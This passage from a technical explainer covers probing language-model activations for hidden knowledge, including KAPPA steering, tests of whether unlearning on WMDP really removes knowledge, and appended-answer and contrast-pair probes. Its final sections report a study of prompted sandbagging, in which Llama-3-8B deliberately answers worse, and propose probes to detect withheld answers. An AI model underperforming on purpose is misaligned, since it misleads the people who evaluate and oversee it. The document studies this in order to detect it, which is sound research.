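To test whether the gap can be closed, Park and colleagues developed KAPPA, which changes the vector until the prediction probe's scores match those of the knowledge probe. If s_know and s_pred are the two probes' scores for vector h, the new vector is

h′ = h + W (WᵀW)⁻¹ (s_know − s_pred),

where the columns of W are the prediction probe's weight vectors. This is the smallest change that makes the scores match.

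For example, with two options and h = (3, 1, 2), the prediction probe reads the first component as the score for A and the second as the score for B, so it gives 3 and 1. The knowledge probe reads the second component for A and the third for B, so it gives 1 and 2. KAPPA changes h to (1, 2, 2), leaving the third component the same. The prediction probe now gives 1 and 2, so B scores higher.

In the main experiments, Park and colleagues multiplied the knowledge scores by 30 before changing a single layer and by 10 before changing several. In the example, a factor of 30 gives (30, 60, 2), which is about 18 times as long as the original vector. The size of the change in a real model depends on the scale of the scores, but the change is no longer the smallest one that would align the two probes.

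The table shows accuracy when KAPPA changed six layers.

| Benchmark | Qwen | Qwen with KAPPA | Qwen's knowledge probe | Llama | Llama with KAPPA | Llama's knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 47.8 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| BBH, algorithmic | 51.0 | 53.6 | 55.4 | 45.1 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| BBH, language | 61.1 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 63.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
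| BBQ-Age | 83.2 | 85.5 | 92.5 | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| BBQ-Religion | 79.6 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 78.1 |

These gains show that the prediction directions affect the answer. They are weaker evidence that the model could have used the information the knowledge probe decoded, because KAPPA computes the probe's answer outside the model and then writes it into those directions. If the scores came from a text-only classifier instead, we would still expect accuracy to rise whenever that classifier was more accurate than the model.

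KAPPA moves a model towards its knowledge probe's answer whether or not that answer is right, so it can lower accuracy when the probe is less accurate than the model. On GSM8k, Qwen3 14B answered 63.5% of questions correctly and its probe only 56.6%. Changing one layer with KAPPA raised the model's agreement with the probe from 63.5% to 73.8% but lowered its accuracy to 53.0%.

*Contrastive activation addition*, one of the methods Park and colleagues used for comparison, may provide better evidence of unused knowledge. It adds the same vector to the activations on every question. Since the correct option can be anywhere in the list, a fixed vector can't supply the answer, and any gain must come from how the model uses its own information. The method raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 62.3% on TruthfulQA and from 59.9% to 65.8% on BBQ-Age. But the vector might only make the model favour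 denials or "undetermined".

### Transfer to other benchmarks

Park and colleagues found that KAPPA mostly didn't work with probes from another benchmark, which is evidence that the knowledge probe doesn't detect a general signal of the correct answer. The exceptions were benchmarks that require similar skills. Probes from the BBH language tasks raised agreement on GSM8k by 4.81 points, and probes from TruthfulQA raised it on BBQ-Age by 5.72 points.

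In the second case, TruthfulQA labeled its options 1 to 4 and BBQ-Age labeled them A to C, so the probes must have detected something other than the labels, such as the correct option's place in the list. But the more cautious answer is often correct in both benchmarks (a denial in TruthfulQA, "undetermined" in BBQ-Age), so either this shared pattern or shared knowledge could explain the transfer.

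### Transfer to free-form answers

Park and colleagues also applied KAPPA while Qwen answered in its own words, without any options. The probes came from the multiple-choice version of each benchmark. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and from 89.7% to 89.9% on BBQ-Age, but fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8k. Park and colleagues take the TruthfulQA result as a sign that KAPPA acts on something more abstract than the option labels.

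On TruthfulQA, the number of correct answers rose from 115 to 122 out of about 276. This gain is unlikely to be luck if KAPPA corrected seven answers and spoiled none, but it could easily be due to chance if KAPPA corrected 30 and spoiled 23. Another language model graded the answers, which adds some error. The gain favours the hidden-knowledge account, but it is small.

The free-form scores also show that a probe at the answer prompt may reveal little about what a model can do. Qwen solved 91.6% of the GSM8k problems when it could write out its work, but the knowledge probe found only 50.3% of the answers at the bracket. The model could solve most of these problems but had not yet worked through them at that point. On TruthfulQA, the probe found 80.1% of the answers, but the model gave only 41.7% in its own words. Recognizing a true answer is easier than producing one, so this gap doesn't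 refute the claim that the model knows more than it says.

The most informative questions are those where the probe is right and the model chooses the wrong option. A researcher could ask the model these questions again without options or KAPPA. If its free-form answers agreed with the probe much more often than with its earlier choices, wording and letter bias could hardly explain the agreement, because there would be no options to choose from.

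## How does the read position affect claims that knowledge was removed or withheld?

When a probe fails at the colon, the fact may be gone from the model's weights, or the model may still have it but have failed at a later step. Probes at the option boundaries and at the end of the options can distinguish some of these cases. The distinction matters when developers claim to have deleted dangerous knowledge from a model (*unlearning*) and when a model may be answering badly on purpose (*sandbagging*).

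### Four explanations for a failed probe

Suppose the planet question ends in "Answer:" and a four-way knowledge probe read at the colon, the final prompt token, does no better than chance. This result could have several explanations. Training may have erased the fact that Mercury is closest to the Sun. The fact may still be in the weights, but not brought into the activations by this prompt. The model may have retrieved each planet's distance from the Sun without comparing the four. Or it may have selected the second option without connecting it to the letter B.

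The table gives the result we would expect at each read position. It is mostly reasoning, as the last column shows.

| State of the fact | Yes/no probe at the option boundaries | Four-way probe at the end of options | Four-way probe at the colon | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone from the weights | Fails | Fails | Fails | Reasoning |
| In the weights but not retrieved | Fails | Fails | Fails | Reasoning |
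| Retrieved, options not compared | Succeeds | Succeeds only if judgments of all four options have reached this token | Fails, unless those judgments have reached the colon | Reasoning |
| Option chosen, not tied to a letter | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails on the letter, but may find the option's place in the list | Partly tested |

The evidence for the last row comes from Wong and colleagues, who could decode the correct option's place before its letter. Their models usually gave the right letter, so the prediction remains untested for models that fail to get from the place to the letter. Detecting this failure would again require permuted labels.

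A deleted fact and one the model didn't retrieve give the same probe results at all three tokens, because the activations don't contain the fact in either case. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to use a different prompt, for example one that leaves out the options and lets the model answer in its own words.

The probe itself may also be at fault. To check, a researcher can train the same kind of probe on the original model, and on questions the altered model should still answer correctly. If it fails there too, its failure on the deleted topic is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

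### The linear-probe test in the WMDP paper

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge. It also proposed an unlearning method called CUT, the forerunner of what later papers call RMU. CUT trains the model to shift its activations on text about a hazardous topic in a fixed direction, from "expert" towards "novice", while keeping its activations on ordinary text close to their old values.

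After CUT, the accuracy of Zephyr-7B fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, where chance is 25%. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But a model could score at chance while still containing the information, so Li and colleagues also trained four-way linear probes on every layer of the unlearned models, using half of the questions for training and half for testing. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues concluded that CUT does more than hide the information superficially.

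They specify which layers they probed but not which token. The prompts ended in "Answer:" and a four-way probe needs one vector per question, so they probably read the activations at the colon. If so, the result is consistent with every row of the table.

CUT makes the second row especially plausible because it acts directly on the activations, so it could leave facts in the weights and stop later layers from using them. Li and colleagues also report that further training restored a model's score on the cybersecurity questions. This suggests that some of the knowledge had survived, although the model may have relearned part of it from the new text.

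The probe may also have overfitted, since it had more than 16,000 weights and half of the biosecurity set is only 760 questions. A yes/no probe at the option boundaries would have been less likely to overfit, and it could have detected judgments that were present there but not at the colon.

The later *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) uses an even narrower test. It trains its four-way probe on the unlearned model's output logits, so the probe can't detect an answer present only in earlier layers or at the option tokens.

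Many researchers still judge unlearning mainly by which answer letters the model chooses. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) treats about 25% accuracy on WMDP as ideal, but warns that low accuracy alone does not show selective forgetting.

### Information that the output step ignores

Even at the final prompt token, a vector can contain an answer that has no effect on the output. Suppose we ignore the rescaling step, the vector has two components, and the unembedding rows for A, B, C and D are (2, 5), (1, 5), (0, 5) and (−1, 5). The second component adds the same amount to all four logits, which softmax cancels. If that component held the number of the correct option, from 1 to 4, a probe could read it perfectly, but it would not affect the letter probabilities.

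Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turn this into a theorem. Let S be the sensitive content, R the vector, Z the output token and C the text so far. For a direction in the vector that has almost no effect on the differences between logits, and under some assumptions about the noise, they show that

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S) and I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²).

I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. ε is the direction's largest effect on the logits after removing the part common to all of them, μ_S is the average position along the direction for content S, and τ² is the noise variance. N is the entropy power of μ_S, which equals its variance if μ_S is normally distributed. With ε = 0.01, a variance of 4 for μ_S and a noise variance of 1, the output carries at most 0.0004 nats of information about the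 content, while the vector carries at least 0.80 nats, a little more than one bit.

The theorem proves that suppressing the output doesn't have to erase the information, but it doesn't show whether real unlearning methods leave the information in place. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that they did in classification networks, where unlearning mainly changed the final classifier's weights and the layers below still represented the forgotten classes.

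In language models, a probe's result depends on the layer it reads as well as the token. *TULIP* (2026) copied the final token's vector from a model that had learned a fact into another model, which then finished the computation. The answer had formed by an intermediate layer, and the later layers mostly converted it into output. An unlearning method that changed only those later layers would leave the answer readable by a probe at the same token, a few layers earlier.

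### A probe that reads the answer tokens

Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested unlearned models with a different kind of probe. At each layer, they trained a decoder to write out the answer from the model's activations at the last token of the question and then at each token of the answer. They made the biosecurity questions in WMDP open-ended by removing the options, and had another language model grade the decoder's answers.

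The decoder results reversed the ranking of the unlearning methods. On the original multiple-choice questions, the RMU model was closest to chance, with 31.2% correct, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. The decoders, however, recovered considerably more knowledge from the RMU model than from the others. The SimNPO, NPO and GradDiff models scored almost zero on the open questions when judged by their outputs, but the decoders still recovered a substantial amount from their activations.

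The same thing happened with harmless material. The correct answer to a question about a news story was the year 2005. A Llama 2 model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 gave 2005.

Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that a model can fail a multiple-choice test if unlearning disrupts the ranking of a few candidates at "a single output position". That is a good reason to test elsewhere, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the read position, because the linear probe on multiple-choice questions and the decoder on open questions also differ in question format, probe size and scoring method. Running a linear probe at both the option boundaries and the colon of the same prompts would isolate that effect better. Neither Li and colleagues nor Reisizadeh and colleagues report this comparison.

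A large decoder can also learn from its own training answers what a typical answer looks like, and a grader who gives partial credit may reward that. The right baseline is a model that never learned the material. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested unlearning methods on image classifiers. After four of the methods, the networks recognised at most 0.02% of the images in the forgotten class, but a new linear classifier trained on their internal features recognised between 70% and 83%. The same procedure reached 45.1% on a network retrained without that class, so more than half of the apparent leak could have come from general features and the new classifier's labels.

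### Appending a candidate answer

A researcher can instead add a candidate answer to the question and read the probe at the answer's last token. For the planet question, the researcher runs the model on "Which planet is closest to the Sun? Mercury", then replaces "Mercury" with "Venus", and so on. A yes/no probe scores each version. The model never has to produce a letter, so a failure to match options to labels can't hide the answer.

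Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, use this reading to define what a model knows. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one. Knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs).

The score can come from a probe or from the model's output probabilities. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score gives a significantly higher average K than every score based on the outputs.

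One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. There are two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B's probability of generating each answer ranks three pairs correctly, so K is 0.375. When the researchers ask the model whether each candidate is right, its probability of answering "True" ranks five pairs correctly, while the probe ranks all eight correctly.

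They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers per question. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best output score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

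Ranking many answers to one question is a stricter test than labeling separate statements as true or false. Gekhman and colleagues point out that success at labeling may reflect the model's uncertainty, since a model can know that one answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Still, as with other knowledge probes, part of the gap may come from the training labels.

### Facts that the model never saw

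Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, applied the appended-answer reading to OLMo 2, a model family whose training text is public, so they could compare facts the models had seen with events after the release cutoff. They report that the 7-billion-parameter model encodes rare facts with 84% separability but answers only 54% of the questions correctly. The two figures measure different things, since the 84% is the probe's average score for correct answers. A probe that also gave wrong answers 0.84 would get the same figure.

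A second test in the same study is closer to a fair comparison. A small classifier scored each of the four answers after the question, and its choice was the one with the highest score. The table gives the percentage correct for the model's letter choice and for the classifier's choice. The first pair of columns covers entities that appear exactly once in the training text. Current events and RealTime QA cover later news, and Ye and colleagues removed any question that one of the models had ever answered correctly without options.

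| Model size | Seen once, letter | Seen once, ranking | Current events, letter | Current events, ranking | RealTime QA, letter | RealTime QA, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 53.64 | 75.70 | 32.92 | 52.93 | 33.88 | 34.55 |
| 13B | 60.92 | 77.45 | 36.36 | 48.60 | 38.18 | 27.88 |
| 32B | 68.23 | 79.36 | 43.81 | 59.54 | 43.64 | 40.61 |

For facts seen once, the ranking beats the letter by 22, 17 and 11 points. Ye and colleagues interpret the difference between internal and output scores as knowledge that the models fail to express. But the ranking also beats the letter by 20, 12 and 16 points on current events, which the models can't have memorized. Something other than stored facts, such as the wording of the options or their general plausibility, must explain those gains, and it could also explain much of the gain on facts seen once. The advantage disappears on RealTime QA, so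 the result seems to depend on how the questions were written.

The letter scores are also lower than they would be if the model always gave its most probable answer, because Ye and colleagues average over eleven replies, ten of them sampled at random. A model that gives the right letter a probability of 70% gets about 0.7 of a point, whereas the classifier gets a full point whenever the right answer scores highest.

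When a model has seen a fact and still answers wrongly, a low internal score at the option tokens is evidence that training erased the fact from the weights. It is better evidence than a low score at the colon, because a supplied answer may help the model retrieve a fact that the question alone doesn't bring up. But Ye and colleagues go too far in treating it as confirmation, since the fact may still be in the weights and come up only under a different wording.

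### Contrast pairs

When the answer is appended, the last token differs between candidates, so a probe could again learn which words tend to be correct. Burns and colleagues proposed a version in 2022 that mostly avoids this. The researcher asks whether a claim is true, appends "Yes" to one copy of the question and "No" to another, and reads the last token of each (described in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026).

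Most of the difference between the two vectors comes from the appended word. To remove that part, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and does the same for "No". Suppose that, along one direction, a true claim gives 12 with "Yes" and 1 with "No", while a false claim gives 8 and 5. The averages are 10 and 3. After subtraction, the true claim gives 2 and −2, and the false claim gives −2 and 2. The "Yes" value minus the "No" value is now 4 for the true claim and −4 for the false one, so the sign separates them.

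The researcher can find such a direction without correct answers, by looking for one along which the two copies of each claim get confident and opposite scores, so the probe can't have learned a benchmark's answer key. However, properties other than truth can also separate the copies. When Canavan and colleagues applied several such methods to political statements, most of the methods tracked the statement's political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Extra punctuation or a character who agreed with a solution also misled the methods on maths problems.

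### Judging an answer and choosing one

Reading a probe at an appended answer is more like reading it at an option boundary than at the colon. When the question comes first, option A's boundary vector depends only on the instructions, the question and option A. Apart from the label and layout, this is the same text as a question with one answer appended. A researcher could therefore get nearly the same reading from an ordinary prompt by moving each option to the top of the list in turn.

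Both readings also have the weakness that the model evaluates a supplied answer without access to the alternatives. A high score for "Mercury" shows that the activations distinguish it from other answers once it is in the text, but not that the model would have chosen it or evaluated it when producing its letter.

For unlearning, that may be the more useful test, because developers want to know whether any trace of the fact remains. To claim that a model is withholding an answer, a researcher also needs to know what happened on the prompt where the model answered badly.

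### When a model answers badly on request

Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, studied how models follow an instruction to underperform. He gave three small models 2,000 ten-option MMLU-Pro questions, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to sandbag. He then repeated both runs with the options rotated, so that each option's letter changed.

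Only Llama-3-8B complied. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, and its answers clustered in the middle of the list. It chose E for 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation, although the rotation changed the content of option E in every question. After the rotation, it correctly answered 72.1% of the questions whose correct answer was E and 4.3% of those whose correct answer was A.

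Overall, the answers depended more on the options' positions than on their content, so a wrong letter is poor evidence that the model didn't know the answer. The pattern is weaker on individual questions. Cacioli had specified in advance that the model should repeat the same letter after rotation on more than half of the questions, but it did so on only 37.3%. On 19.7%, it chose the same content under its new letter.

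The accuracy figures also show that content still affected the model's answers. The model chose E 72% of the time when E was correct and about 47% of the time when E was wrong. If it had ignored content, these rates would have been equal. The letters it chose therefore carried some information about what it knew, though much less than its honest answers did.

Each position kept its letter throughout the study, so Cacioli couldn't tell whether the model preferred the letter E or the fifth position. Permuting the labels would separate the two.

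### A probe comparison for sandbagging

Cacioli recorded only the answers, so the study can't show whether Llama-3-8B worked out the correct option before it gave another letter. A researcher could check this by training knowledge probes on the honest prompts and testing them on the sandbagging prompts, with probes at the option boundaries, the end of the options and the final prompt token.

The instruction would have to come before the question. If it came after the options, probes read at or before the end of the options would give the same results on the honest and sandbagging prompts, however the model then answered.

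When the sandbagging instruction comes first, the probes may still find the correct option at the option boundaries and at the end of the options but not at the final prompt token. That would mean the model evaluated the options but didn't carry the result to the token where it chooses a letter. If the probes also succeed at the final prompt token, the correct answer reached that token and the model output something else. If they fail everywhere, the instruction may have stopped the model from evaluating the options, or it may have shifted the activations so much that probes trained on honest prompts no longer work. Training new probes on the sandbagging prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

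Prediction probes and knowledge probes need different baselines. A prediction probe could reach 51% by always answering E. A knowledge probe should be compared with the model's honest accuracy of 38.0%. If it stayed near that level on the sandbagging prompts, where the model's own letters were right only 21.7% of the time, that would be good evidence of a withheld answer. The deception-probe experiment from September 2026 doesn't include this comparison because its probes read the responses, not the prompts.
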